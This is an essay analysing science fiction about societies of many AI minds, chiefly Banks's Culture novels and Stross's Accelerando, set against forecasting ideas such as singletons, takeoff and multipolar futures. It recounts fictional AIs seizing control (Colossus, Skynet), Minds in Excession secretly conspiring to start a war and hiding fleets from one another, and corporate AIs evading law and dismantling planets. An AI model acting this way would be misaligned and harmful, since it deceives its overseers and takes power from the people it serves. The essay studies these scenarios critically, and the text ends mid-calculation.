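# Science fiction about economies and societies of many competing AI minds

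## Machine societies in fiction and the single-awakening plot

Most of the famous stories about artificial intelligence feature a single machine. A smaller body of science fiction has thousands or billions of machine minds that own things, quarrel, copy themselves, go to war with one another and sometimes hold jobs. The Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, the British writer Charles Stross and the Finnish writer Hannu Rajaniemi took this idea further than most. They wrote their novels to entertain, but each also had to decide who owns what in a society of machine minds, who can give orders, and what protects the weak from the strong. AI forecasters argue over much the same questions, particularly whether power will end up with one AI system or many.

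### One machine wakes

In the common plot, engineers build a machine for some large task, usually a military one. The machine becomes conscious, or at least develops aims of its own, and turns on its builders. A single struggle between the machine and humanity then decides the future.

D. F. Jones, a Royal Navy commander, wrote a pure example of the single-awakening plot in *Colossus* (1966). His future United States hands control of its nuclear arsenal to Colossus, a computer inside the Rocky Mountains. Colossus soon discovers that the Soviet Union has built a counterpart, Guardian, and demands a communications link to it. When the two governments become frightened and cut the link, the machines launch missiles until it is restored. From then on they act as one, and by the end Colossus governs the world. For a few chapters, the novel has two machine powers, built by enemies, that might have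 bargained or fought, but Jones merges them and returns to the plot of a single machine and humanity.

The *Terminator* films, which James Cameron began in 1984, lack even that complication. In *Terminator 2* (1991) we learn that Skynet, a computer network in charge of American nuclear weapons, became self-aware and that its frightened operators tried to switch it off. It fired missiles at Russia so that the Russian counterattack would kill its enemies at home. The human survivors then fought a war against Skynet, which the heroes can hope to prevent by stopping one company from building one machine.

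Skynet has since become such common shorthand that a reporter could joke that "Skynet is coming for us" in The Space Review's *The rapture of the wonks*, an account of a talk Stross gave in Washington, and expect readers to understand. Stross had a less dramatic worry, that people would use AI to take away other people's agency. He mused that joint-stock corporations may already behave as an AI would, because the humans inside them are interchangeable, their motives are often impossible to make out, and they don't seem to serve humanity's needs. If the comparison holds, it suggests another difference from Skynet, since there are many corporations and they compete with each other.

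A lone machine has nobody to trade with and only people to fear. It needs no contracts, courts or reputation. Most questions about machine society therefore don't arise in the single-awakening plot, because it has only one machine mind.

### Some terms

In a *multipolar future*, many AI systems or their owners share power, and none can dictate to the rest. The opposite is a *singleton*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" that can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. A machine dictator would fit this definition, and so would a sufficiently strong world government made up entirely of humans.

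A singleton need not be a single mind. In a message of November 1998, when he was still looking for a good definition, Bostrom wrote that a singleton "could contain lots of independent minds". As an example of what it would exclude, he gave the economist Robin Hanson's scenario of a Darwinian race to colonise space that wastes resources on a cosmic scale. A society of billions of separate minds is a singleton if some common body can overrule them all. A world can be multipolar with only two minds, provided neither can overrule the other, which is roughly where Colossus and Guardian stood before they joined.

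*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days or months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. The single-awakening plot nearly always has a fast takeoff, because if a machine needed twenty years to surpass its makers, other machines would probably have reached a similar level by then.

An *uploaded mind*, which Hanson calls an "em", is a software copy of a person's brain. Anyone who can copy a file can copy such a mind, so a single upload might become a workforce or an army, and novelists have often used this idea. An *AI agent* is an AI system that acts on its own over many steps, for instance by buying, selling, writing code or sending messages. AI agents already exist, while uploads remain fictional.

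### Machine populations from Butler to Vinge

The idea that machines might form a population predates the computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an Englishman living in New Zealand who later became a well-known satirist, sent a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* under the name Cellarius. *Darwin Among the Machines* applied the theory in *On the Origin of Species*, published four years earlier, to clocks and steam engines. Butler suggested that machines form their own kingdom, with genera and species, and that usefulness to people does for them what natural selection does for animals and plants. He also described machines as competing with each other, and thought that watches, which descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, might one day drive clocks to extinction.

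Butler's machines compete only through customers, who choose, for example, between a watch and a clock. He expected the machines of the far future to be free of jealousy, avarice and ambition, and so to have nothing to quarrel about. They would keep people roughly as people keep horses and dogs, and treat them well, because machines would still need human help to reproduce. He closed by calling for war to the death against every machine. It is hard to say how much of this is a joke.

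*Software* (1982), by the American mathematician and computer scientist Rudy Rucker, depicts robots with their own politics. It is now the first novel in his *The Ware Tetralogy* (2010). The robots, called boppers, live on the Moon. Their designer, Cobb Anderson, had concluded that nobody could write an intelligent program, so he set up conditions in which one might evolve. The robots built copies of themselves and fought over the parts, and cosmic rays scrambled their programs. By the time of the story, they have thrown off human control and have a city and factories but no government. Computer chips serve almost as money. Each bopper lasts ten months and spends that time struggling to build its successor.

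The conflict arises because a few boppers have grown enormous and want to absorb the small boppers, and humans too, into their own memories. GAX runs a chip factory, TEX the tanks that grow human organs, and MEX the museum. Wagstaff, a snake-shaped digging robot who has to haul ore to GAX in exchange for chips, thinks being absorbed is being eaten and is ready to fight. Ralph Numbers, the old hero of the revolt against humans, tells him that "struggle alone has driven the boppers forward", then says he may let the big boppers absorb him. MEX has made him an offer, and the thought of perfect security tempts him. The two robots show two of the main attitudes to a singleton. Wagstaff would rather be poor and separate, while Ralph, who has already had thirty-six bodies, does not see what he would lose.

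Rucker then lets the revolution happen, but it goes badly because the rebels face a free-rider problem. When the small boppers storm GAX's factory, most of them start filling sacks with chips. A digger working with explosives complains that the others are only stealing and are no help in killing GAX. All of them would be safer with GAX gone, but each does better, for the moment, by looting. GAX recovers, and its drones knock out the attackers with electromagnets. It dies only because a human visitor who has got hold of the trigger presses it without quite meaning to. Ralph never gets to decide about merging, because a surgical machine jumps on him and takes his software.

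In Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* (1989) and *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), the TechnoCore is a community of AIs that broke away from human control centuries before the story begins but still operates the gates people use to travel between worlds. Its members disagree about what to do with humanity. According to the plot summary published by the reference company EBSCO, the Volatiles want to remove humanity, the Stables believe in continued coexistence, and the Ultimates would make way for a negotiated new order. Shmoop's study guide *The TechnoCore* instead describes the Ultimates as indifferent to humans and interested only in knowing everything. Humanity survives partly because no single faction is in charge. That arrangement may not last, because the Core's many AIs are also trying to build a single Ultimate Intelligence that could predict whatever they still cannot.

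The American writer Vernor Vinge limited his superhuman minds in another way. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the laws of nature differ from one region of the galaxy to the next. *A Finite Future* (2011) explains that this device keeps superhuman intelligence from putting an end to all stories. Thought is impossible in the Unthinking Depths at the centre. Further out is the Slow Zone, which contains Earth and where nothing travels faster than light. Next comes the Beyond, with faster-than-light ships and many intelligent species, and outside that is the Transcend, home of the Powers, godlike intelligences that need not start out as machines. Whole civilisations from the upper Beyond often transcend and, as the publisher Macmillan describes it, disappear from the stories of those below.

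The Powers have little to do with lesser beings, partly because the lower regions would be fatal to them. They are also short-lived, usually lasting a couple of decades by the estimate of readers on the forum LessWrong, though that is a long time for minds that think so much faster than a human civilisation. After that a Power burns out or vanishes. Unusually, this constant turnover keeps the world multipolar without a treaty or a balance of forces.

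Human researchers from the Straumli Realm, working on a planet barely inside the Transcend, open an ancient archive and release the Blight, an old and malignant Power. Unlike most Powers, it takes an interest in lesser species, and it is unusually good at fighting its peers. According to EBSCO's summary of the novel, the same accident also produces a countermeasure, which the crew of a starship race to activate. They succeed, but this sets back a large part of galactic civilisation. The novel thus returns to the single-awakening plot, but in a galaxy that already has other Powers, which help little.

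### Banks, Stross and Rajaniemi

Banks's Culture series, which runs from *Consider Phlebas* (1987) to *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), describes a civilisation without money in which superhuman machines called Minds run the ships and habitats and biological people live among them in comfort. Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) follows one family through a takeoff that produces an economy no ordinary person can take part in. Stross wrote it as a string of magazine stories between 1998 and 2003, and considers it "a lot less optimistic" than some of its admirers do. Rajaniemi's trilogy, *The Quantum Thief* (2010), *The Fractal Prince* (2012) and *The Causal Angel* (2014), takes place in a solar system where a handful of people have copied their own minds in vast numbers, put the copies to work, and fallen out with one another.

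Wagstaff's fear applies to all of these books. If some minds are much bigger than others, what holds the society together and stops the big ones from consuming the rest? Banks, Stross and Rajaniemi give different answers, which cannot all be right. Where does each one fail when compared with what economists know about competition, what engineers know about computers, and how AI agents behave when researchers let them trade and bargain? Did forecasters, meaning anyone who publishes reasoned claims about how advanced AI will develop, learn anything from these novels beyond vocabulary?

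## How the Culture's machine minds cooperate without money or government

In Banks's novels the big minds leave the small ones alone because they would gain almost nothing by consuming them, and any that tried would have to face other big minds. Banks explained this reasoning in *A few notes on The Culture*, an essay he posted to a Usenet newsgroup, an early kind of internet forum, on 10 August 1994, according to *The Revolutionary Optimism of Iain M. Banks' Culture Novels* (2017). He first warns readers that the Culture doesn't exist, then defends it as though it might. Its thirty trillion people and its machines live thinly scattered through the galaxy, with no laws, no money and nothing a visitor would recognise as a government.

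### Why empires fail in space

On a planet, power depends on territory. An army can surround a rebellious town until it runs out of food. A ship or habitat in space has to make nearly everything it needs, so Banks thinks a distant government would have little control over it. The government could still attack, because life support is fragile, but it would probably destroy what it hoped to profit from. It might attack anyway to frighten other ships and habitats. Banks doubts that this works for long, and reckons that a government that kills a hundred rebels will face two or three hundred by the end of the day.

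He concedes that governments could win such struggles, and assumes that some did before the Culture formed. But they have to win every time, because the rebels need only one victory. The people aboard any one ship depend on the same air and machinery, so he expects them to look after each other. He calls the result "socialism within, anarchy without".

The weak point is the claim that the rebels need to win only once. An empire can reconquer what it has lost, so the claim holds only if free habitats are also easy to defend. *Consider Phlebas* gives a reason to think they are. In a passage quoted in the philosopher Joseph Heath's *Why the Culture Wins* (2017), the Culture is at war with the Idirans, a religious empire committed to holding planets and frontiers. The Culture falls back, moves or abandons its habitats, and hides in most of the galaxy while it builds warships. It has no capital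 city to lose. These advantages protect a ship from an empire, but they do much less to protect passengers from the ship, which they can't leave unless it lets them off.

### Minds, drones and people

Banks also believed that a planned economy can be both more productive and more moral than a market, though he admitted this view was unfashionable. A market tries everything and keeps what works, but he considered it blind because it can't distinguish unused matter from a conscious being who is suffering. Intelligence lets planners choose distant goals and work towards them. He thought the planned economies of the twentieth century lacked the constant involvement of ordinary citizens in setting the goals and designing the plans.

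In the Culture, machines too simple to be conscious do the factory work, so neither people nor intelligent machines are exploited. If a job needs an intelligent supervisor, someone takes it on for pleasure. Minds run the starships, the largest of which carry millions of inhabitants. Each of these ships holds everything the Culture knows and can make anything the Culture can make. People travel, play, make art, and take turns as go-betweens when a habitat's machines carry out a public decision. Drones are separate machines of roughly human intelligence. The starships need neither people nor drones, and Banks describes the status of both as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

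Other AIs design the Minds to want to live and to find experience rewarding, and the galaxy gives them plenty to experience. Banks thinks such a mind would be bored by the idea of filling the universe with copies of itself. Katarzyna Fetlińska's *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* (2018) describes how the Minds in *Excession* also invent universes with different physical laws and play in them, which they call Infinite Fun. A Mind occupied in this way needs little that other Minds have.

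### Manners, drones and votes

The Culture keeps order first through manners. People who behave badly stop getting invitations to parties and find sarcastic anonymous articles about themselves on the network. Banks says those who crave power usually end up playing elaborate games. A determined megalomaniac can have a private starship, but not an AI to fly it. Contact, the branch of the Culture that deals with other civilisations, will follow the ship and stop its owner from becoming the god of a less advanced planet.

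A murderer is offered treatment and gets a *slap-drone*, a machine that follows the offender for life to prevent a second murder. Heath points out that this also deters others, and that a society with such drones no longer needs criminal courts, which are one of the main reasons for having a state. The drone works partly by embarrassment. The hero of *The Player of Games* (1988) explains that someone with a slap-drone doesn't get invited to many parties (quoted in Alan Jacobs, *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, 2009).

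Citizens settle public questions by referendum. Anyone may propose a ballot on anything, and everyone who can reasonably claim that the result affects them can vote, including machines. Just before the Idiran war, ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. The minority declared itself neutral and split off. Millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals, the ring-shaped artificial worlds where most people live, never fully rejoined. Passengers on a starship have less say, though Banks writes that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen".

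Some emergencies move too fast for a vote, so a few senior Minds form an unelected committee. The one in *Excession* calls itself the Interesting Times Gang, and according to the blog SelfAwarePatterns, it assembles whenever a major problem arises. Special Circumstances, the covert part of Contact, does work the Culture would be ashamed to do openly, such as manipulating foreign societies and sometimes killing people. In *Use of Weapons* (1990), one of its agents compares its territory to a black hole, where the ordinary rules of right and wrong break down. When a recruit says this sounds like an excuse for bad behaviour, the agent agrees that it may be.

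A small number of AIs also turn out badly. They can choose a redesign, a more limited role, or exile under supervision. A Mind can enforce any of these measures against a human or a drone, but the Culture has only other Minds to enforce them against a Mind.

### The conspiracy in *Excession*

*Excession* (1996) shows what happens when some of those Minds misbehave. A black sphere that seems older than the universe appears at the edge of Culture space, and the Interesting Times Gang takes charge of the response. The Affront, who live nearby, are jolly company but delight in cruelty to their subject species and their own females. The Culture would like to stop them, but the Affront want friendly relations and have given it no excuse to intervene.

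Some Minds plot to give the Culture a reason to attack the Affront and end their cruelty. A Culture warship called the *Attitude Adjuster* helps a group of Affronters steal stored Culture warships left over from the Idiran war. The Affront, who now think they have a chance of seizing the sphere, go to war. Fetlińska attributes the plot to the Gang as a whole. TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, attributes it to rogue Minds, which fits the story better because, as Kirkus Reviews noted, much of the suspense comes from Minds that suspect other Minds.

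Other Minds, rather than a police force or court, become suspicious and compare notes. One warship, the *Killing Time*, asks several ships to store copies of its mind and then makes a suicidal attack on the stolen fleet. According to TV Tropes, it takes control of the *Attitude Adjuster*'s mind and leads that ship to conclude that it has done something unforgivable, and the *Attitude Adjuster* then kills itself. The *Sleeper Service*, a ship that had nominally left the Culture, arrives with eighty thousand warships it has built in secret. The sphere vanishes and the short war ends without making the Affront any kinder.

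Apart from the *Attitude Adjuster*'s suicide, the penalties are unclear. TV Tropes says only that the conspirators were "apparently punished". Culture ships had fired on each other, but the reviewer at kara.reviews saw few lasting consequences and thought an empire run by humans would have torn itself apart.

The Culture's strict rule against reading another's mind helps the plotters keep their secrets and lets the *Sleeper Service* hide its fleet. Thought and memory are almost the only private property the Culture recognises, and Minds regard reading someone else's mind as disgusting. A ship called the *Grey Area* does it anyway, to catch and torment people guilty of genocide. The other Minds shun it and give it an obscene nickname, but they don't stop it, so shunning fails against a Mind that doesn't care for company. The Culture survives the affair because its Minds are roughly equal in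 strength and some are suspicious by temperament, which is less reassuring than if good manners had been enough.

### Minds that take after their makers

The plotters were trying to rescue the Affront's victims, out of a concern that earlier generations had built into the Culture's machines. *Look to Windward* (2000), in passages Fetlińska quotes, explains that AIs "reflect the civilisational demeanour of their source species". Anyone building a mind greater than their own would be foolish to make one that loathed them. Some civilisations in the novel tried to build AIs with none of their makers' values. These "perfect AIs" almost immediately chose to Sublime, or leave the material universe for good.

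Banks optimistically has the neutral machine leave, when it might just as easily have stayed and taken everything for some purpose of its own. Even so, if a mind with no inherited values has no interest in looking after anyone, then intelligence alone doesn't produce kindness, and the makers have to build it in. They may also build in something worse, since an AI that took after the Affront would presumably enjoy cruelty as they do.

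*The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (2025), a deliberately hostile reading in a blog post, reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. The novels contain superintelligences outside the Culture that don't share its values, so intelligence alone can't explain why the Minds are good. The post also notes that some Minds drift far enough to go rogue and the others destroy them. If Minds can't or won't inspect each other beforehand, they have to rely on watching each other and using force. The 1994 essay is less blunt, but the offer of redesign or supervised exile it describes also assumes that design sometimes fails.

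### What prices do that a plan must do

Economists had objected to planning long before Banks defended it. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that if the state owns all the mines, machines and factories, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices, and planners can't tell whether a bridge is cheaper in steel or in timber. Friedrich Hayek added in 1945 that the knowledge planners need is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it concerns a particular place on a particular day and is never written down. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people who use tin start to save it without needing to know why.

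The objection also has a computational form. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich showed how to write a plan as a *linear programming* problem, which means choosing the quantity of every good so as to maximise a weighted total, within the limits of the available resources. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, asked how long it would take to solve for a whole country. For the best methods he knew of, the guaranteed number of steps was proportional to

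(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε)

where n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of constraints and ε is the error that the planners will tolerate. If m grows in step with n, the work grows as n^3.5. Tolerating a bigger error saves very little, because ε appears only inside a logarithm.

The Soviet Union of 1983 made about twelve million distinct products. Good software on a desktop computer of 2012 could solve a planning problem of that size in a few minutes, which Shalizi generously rounded down to one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to count them as two goods. With a thousand locations, which he thought a very low figure, the plan has twelve billion quantities. Computing time grows as the 3.5th power of the number of goods, so a plan a thousand times larger takes about thirty billion times as long, or roughly a thousand years. Getting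 back to one second would take about thirty-five doublings of computer speed, or another half century at the traditional pace. If the number of goods grew a millionfold instead, it would take just under seventy doublings, or a little over a century. Shalizi said he would eagerly read a novel by Banks in which planning becomes feasible in the early twenty-second century.

Minds can presumably do this arithmetic, and it has already become easier in theory. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song found a method whose number of steps grows roughly as n^2.4, which by the same rough estimate cuts the thousand years to about six months. Banks's self-sufficient ships would help even more. Shalizi noted that a problem takes far less computation if it splits into unconnected parts, but that a national economy doesn't split, since every industry draws on the same workers. A thousand habitats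 that barely trade need only a thousand separate plans, each taking a second to compute. Fixed costs are harder to handle. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much empty as full, and Shalizi knew of no efficient general method for problems with many such costs.

More computing power would not correct false data. Soviet managers lied to the planners about what they had and what they could make, because their careers depended on the answers. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) of *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about Soviet planning, says that a manager judged by the number of products would rather make ten million bad ones than 9,999,999 excellent ones. *Optimizing things in the USSR* repeats a researcher's complaint that cleaning data took up 90 per cent of his time. Banks has a fair answer to the problem of false reports, since a factory machine with no career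 and no fear has little reason to lie.

He has less of an answer to what the plan should maximise. Someone has to decide how many towels are worth one lab coat, and so on for billions of pairs of goods. A human planner would have to make up most of the numbers. Shalizi considered putting plans to a vote, but found that people could vote only on summaries. The planning staff would have to fill in the rest, which means making further choices about what matters. In the Culture, people vote and a Mind fills in the rest, so the Mind decides far more than the voters do.

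An economy also needs a way to find out whether people like what they get. A market provides one constantly, through prices and through full or empty shelves, and Shalizi knew of no other mechanism as rich or as easy to use. He did not admire markets, which respond only to people with money, and Banks would have agreed with him on that. A Mind could learn what everyone wants by talking to each person and watching how they live. That might well meet Hayek's objection, but it requires a machine that knows every household intimately, whereas a shopkeeper can sell someone bread without knowing anything about them.

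Even Minds can't make more of something unique. In *Look to Windward*, a famous composer is to give a concert on an Orbital. Anyone can have a perfect simulation, but people want to be in the stadium, where seats are limited. They start trading favours for tickets, such as inviting people they can't stand to dinner or agreeing to go camping. The Orbital's Mind remarks with amusement that they have reinvented money. Jacobs takes the episode as evidence that no society can escape scarcity altogether. The Excession was also unique, and the Minds behaved considerably worse over it than the concertgoers did over tickets.

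### Utopia or dystopia

Readers who dislike the Culture usually object first to its surveillance. Jacobs describes an Orbital's Mind as monitoring every inhabitant to make sure they are content, though it seems to stop if asked. Minds also invented the Culture's language, Marain, to shape how its speakers think. Yet they often misjudge outsiders. In the backstory of *Look to Windward*, Contact secretly encourages reform among the Chelgrians, a people with a strict caste system, and sets off a civil war that kills billions. Jacobs suspects that the Minds can predict and manage mainly people who speak their language and use their drugs.

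*The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* goes much further, arguing that the Minds must be controlling people, probably through their genes, and that humans are "closer to pets than independent agents". The post reasons that so vast a population should include fanatics, sociopaths and people raising armies of clones, but it finds almost none, and says that the Culture has to recruit an outsider when it needs a sociopath. This argument relies heavily on what the novels leave out. One reader on Hacker News replied that a threat Banks never wrote about may still exist in his world, and a commenter on the post recalled two groups in *Look to Windward* who quarrel for centuries over a cable-car system. The author also deleted a mention of a ship that an AI had made up, after a reader couldn't find it in the books.

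The word "pets" is harder to dismiss, since Banks used it himself. Fetlińska answers that the Minds share human emotions and a love of stories, that they feel a duty to know and care for their passengers, and that some would die for them. The novels support all of this, but a good owner might feel much the same about a dog, so it doesn't rule out the comparison. A better answer is that anyone may leave, as the neutral faction did, although people who go lose the Culture's technology and Contact supervises where they settle.

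Yannick Rumpala's *Artificial intelligences and political organization* (2012) describes the Culture as a civilisation built on anarchist principles, in which intelligent machines do most of the managing. Whether the machines also rule depends on what happens when a Mind refuses to carry out a vote. Banks says the machines usually do what people vote for, but he gives voters no way to force them to. People in the Culture are free because the Minds want them to be, and they would have no defence if the Minds collectively decided otherwise.

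Heath accepts that people in the Culture are free, but thinks that freedom has left them with nothing important to do. In his view, Contact gives them a cause. It goes from world to world helping the side that shares the Culture's values, and so turns other societies into copies of the Culture. Heath compares it to the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who absorb every species they meet, except that the Culture believes it is only helping. Jacobs similarly concludes that a society without struggles of its own will always need enemies abroad. In his doctoral thesis, *The Culture of 'The Culture'*, Joseph Norman rejects the comparison with an empire and argues that constant self-examination keeps the Culture from becoming one, although the conspirators in *Excession* examined their consciences and still decided to start a war.

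## How the economy of Accelerando outgrows people

People in the Culture are safe because earlier engineers built machines that would care about them, but nobody in *Accelerando* does this. Its machines grow out of tax avoidance, patent filing and junk mail, and each new kind spreads because it gives its users a small advantage over everyone else. Eventually the machines have their own economy with no place for people, although nobody decided to exclude them.

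*Accelerando* (Stross, 2005) follows several generations of the Macx family. Mock news bulletins on the state of the solar system interrupt the story and contain most of the economics.

### Agents, shell companies and lobsters

Early in the twenty-first century, Manfred Macx supports himself by giving away business ideas. Grateful strangers pay for his hotels and flights, so he hardly uses money, and the American tax authorities suspect him of racketeering. His glasses connect him to a swarm of software agents that read for him, block advertisements and look up local laws. Stross calls this outer layer of Manfred's mind his *metacortex*. In the third chapter, a mugger steals the glasses, and Manfred sits on the cobbles with no idea what has happened, because much of his memory has gone with them.

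Companies have also handed their affairs to software. Manfred hears on the news that Microsoft has been broken up and that the resulting companies have automated their legal work. They set up subsidiaries, float them on the stock market and swap ownership of them, rather as bacteria swap genes. Before the government can serve a tax demand, the company named on it has ceased to exist, though the same people are still writing the same software in the same Mumbai offices. This doesn't take superhuman intelligence, because a court needs a defendant that exists for at least a few weeks.

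The first machine minds to ask for help are California spiny lobsters, which a laboratory uploaded one neuron at a time. They have absorbed some language software, escaped onto the internet and taken over the website of a Moscow computer club. They telephone Manfred and say, in terrible English, that they want to defect and get away from humans altogether. Bob Franklin, an investor Manfred knows, needs a crew for a robot factory on a comet, which is too far away for anyone on Earth to control the factory by radio. Manfred offers him the lobsters on condition that he gives them an employment contract.

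Franklin objects that the lobsters are only software. Manfred answers that people will soon be uploading themselves, Franklin probably among them, and that the law will treat uploaded people the way it treats the lobsters now. That morning he also patented the use of lobsters as spacecraft pilots and gave the patent to a foundation, so Franklin can go ahead only on Manfred's terms. The lobsters get their freedom through this commercial threat, without any judge or legislature considering the matter. The laboratory has uploaded kittens as well, and its owner hopes to pay his taxes by giving them to the Pentagon as guidance systems for bombs. Manfred argues for the kittens too, but he has no patent that would let him set terms for their use.

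Three years later, Stross writes, Manfred means to "set the companies free". *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models* (Marszalski, 2021) describes his scheme as a planning system for the Italian communists, made of interlocking companies with no staff. Together the companies would carry out a central plan, while each one dealt with the outside world as an ordinary firm does. Marszalski considers it more a thought experiment than a real alternative to the market, and Manfred soon moves on to other things. But his method gives machines legal rights without anyone having to argue for them the way Manfred argued for the lobsters. The law already treats a company as a person that can own property, sign contracts and sue, and a machine has all of those rights once software replaces the directors and staff.

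Manfred's daughter Amber later uses the same kind of legal device to escape from her mother. She sells herself as a slave to a shell company in Yemen, which sends her to Jupiter. A trust owns the company for her benefit, so in effect she owns her owner. The trick is funny and humane, and it relies on the same weakness in the law that the Microsoft subsidiaries exploit.

### Taking the planets apart

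By the fourth decade of the century, a thousand trillion processors surround the human population and do most of the thinking. Amber sets self-copying factories to work on the moons of Jupiter, connects their computers to her own mind and becomes a queen there. In the fifth decade, cheap treatments for ageing ruin the insurance industry, which had relied on people continuing to fall ill and die. The crash lasts almost fifty hours and brings down much of the world's stock market.

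The bulletin calls the next stage "the moment of maximum change". About ten billion people are alive, each with a billion software agents. Mercury has been turned into solar-powered computers, and Venus is next. "Companies are alive," the narrator adds in passing. The builders are working toward a *Matrioshka brain*, a set of nested shells of computers around the Sun that use nearly all of its light. Each shell runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. In the first chapter, in an Amsterdam bar, Manfred had proposed building one instead of sending people to Mars.

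Amber has meanwhile sent uploaded copies of herself and a few dozen others to look for aliens near a brown dwarf three light years away. Their starship is the size of a drinks can and is propelled by lasers near Jupiter. About three years after it arrives, in Stross's sixth chapter, the lasers go dark without warning and strand the crew. Contact with the aliens also releases a self-copying virus among Earth's companies, which were already half intelligent, and makes them more intelligent, according to Canavan's *Capital as Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

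The machines that come out of all this are far beyond human understanding, and people call them the Vile Offspring. They take the inner planets apart for computing material. Humans who can't or won't join them flee outwards, many as far as Saturn, where founding a limited company is illegal for reasons the earlier chapters make clear. The law doesn't reach the Vile Offspring, who live elsewhere. They keep sending the refugees reconstructed copies of historical figures, who all need somewhere to live. Stross has compared these arrivals to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a computer with so many requests that it can't do anything else.

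### Looking for the moment of awakening

In the second chapter, the narrator says the Singularity will come in about a decade, when the solar system has enough computing power to run one million instructions per second for every gram of the planets' mass. By the fourth chapter the solar system has passed that mark, but the narrator calls it "still pretty dumb". On the starship, Amber's companion Pierre argues that the Singularity happened in 1969, when the first packets of data crossed the network that became the internet. Another passenger thinks the Singularity is religious nonsense.

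Canavan reads the novel as a search for the moment of the Singularity, in which the narrator keeps proposing moments and rejecting them. He thinks the last third of the book suggests that the real moment came when corporations, rather than computers, became self-aware. This fits both the plot and Stross's later remark that joint-stock companies may already behave as an AI would. But it doesn't supply a date either, because companies are automating their lawyers in the first chapter and are alive by the fifth, and Stross never shows when one becomes self-aware.

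Stopping one company, as the heroes of *Terminator 2* hope to do, would not have prevented all this in *Accelerando*. A country could have banned companies without human directors or required a court to approve each new subsidiary, but at the time this would have seemed a dull question of corporate law, and the country would have lost business to others. Saturn's refugees pass such a law several decades later, when it is too late to prevent what happened.

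The growth comes mainly from hardware. A reader replying to Stross on LessWrong compared the novel with Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, where a dangerous program takes off as soon as someone runs it. *Accelerando* has no such program, and computing power keeps growing until society as a whole becomes incomprehensible to people. Another reader pointed out that Vinge's program, the Blight, also needs a region of space where fast computing is possible, so the two novels differ less than the comparison suggests.

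### What Economics 2.0 is

In the eighth decade, the narrator introduces Economics 2.0, a set of "superior deterministic resource allocation algorithms". It has made capitalism and the last great trading empire, run from Hong Kong, obsolete, and both have collapsed. Later, in passages that Marszalski quotes, Manfred's grandson Sirhan explains why people can't easily join in. An unmodified human, he says, could no more retrain for it than a seagull could. Some people uploaded themselves and ran many copies to keep up, but a thousand copies of a human still think like a human. Others can add extensions that let them take full part, but these replace the continuous thread of a person's consciousness with "a journal file of bid/request transactions between various agents".

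Stross says hardly anything else about how it works, and these two descriptions don't fit together easily. A resource allocation algorithm sounds like the planner Banks wanted, which collects the facts and computes who should get what, while bids and requests sound like an auction among many separate owners. The two can be combined. Operators of some electricity markets, for example, collect bids from power stations and then solve an optimisation problem to decide which should run. But it matters a great deal which part dominates. If a single plan governs everything, someone chose what it should maximise, and the solar system has something close to a singleton. In an auction, power may still be spread over billions of agents. Stross never settles this, so *Accelerando* is multipolar for most of its length but possibly not at the end.

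Accelerando doesn't explain who owns the agents, what they want the matter and energy for, or what stops a strong agent from ignoring the bids and taking what it likes. Minds in the Culture would notice a thief and act together against it. The Vile Offspring presumably need a similar safeguard, since bids are worthless if nobody has to honour them.

The narrator excuses these gaps by saying that so much computation goes on inside the shells of computers that an outsider could never receive enough data to follow it. This is reasonable up to a point, and it also spares Stross from having to invent an economy that no human could understand.

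#### Two readings of the economics

Marszalski reads the book as a dystopia that grows out of a hopeful idea. Manfred believes in *agalmics*, the writer Robert Levin's term for the study of producing and sharing goods that aren't scarce. A programmer who gives away source code, for example, gains users who report bugs, and the users gain a program. Manfred tells his fiancée that resource allocation will no longer be a problem within a decade. Marszalski thinks the trouble starts when the economy becomes so efficient that it stops serving human needs such as love, jokes, games and dinner. He cites Bostrom's warning that this kind of evolution might leave no niche for minds built like ours.

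Marszalski also says that energy and computing power are no longer scarce under Economics 2.0. This is probably wrong, because nobody would dismantle Mercury for material they already had enough of, and an economy without scarcity would have little use for allocation algorithms. Manfred's forecast turns out to be badly wrong. Goods that people want become cheap, but the machines want more computing power and can use any amount of matter to get it. Economists have studied the separate question of whether people could still earn a living alongside such minds.

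The critic Steven Shaviro discusses *Accelerando* in *The Singularity Is Here*, an essay in *Red planets*, edited by Bould and Miéville (2009). A review in the magazine Strange Horizons summarizes his argument. Shaviro regards the usual hopes for the Singularity as "a fantasy of finance capital" because they promise abundance for everyone without any change in who holds power. He uses *Accelerando* to show what would happen instead, with all-powerful corporate AIs preying on humanity in an endless pursuit of "computational surplus value". In Marx, surplus value is the value workers produce beyond their wages, which the owner keeps.

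The two critics therefore disagree about whether capitalism survives. The narrator says that it collapsed, which supports Marszalski, while the companies still exist and keep growing, which supports Shaviro. But a capitalist in Marx's sense owns something and collects the profit, and Stross never shows anyone doing that inside Economics 2.0. Shaviro's account suits the earlier stages better, when people still owned shares in the companies that were escaping their control. A reviewer on the website Fourmilab wrote in 2011 that the companies were the original part of the novel, and that the rest was essentially the future that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had forecast in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The reviewer compares sentient financial derivatives to spam, which few of the people who predicted email foresaw.

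### Checking the arithmetic

Stross includes enough numbers in the bulletins to check them against one another. He measures computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Some online copies drop the superscripts, so 10^28 appears as 1028 and the comparisons no longer work.

In the fourth decade, nine billion people provide about 10^28 MIPS of brainpower. That makes

10^28 ÷ (9 × 10^9) ≈ 10^18 MIPS per brain.

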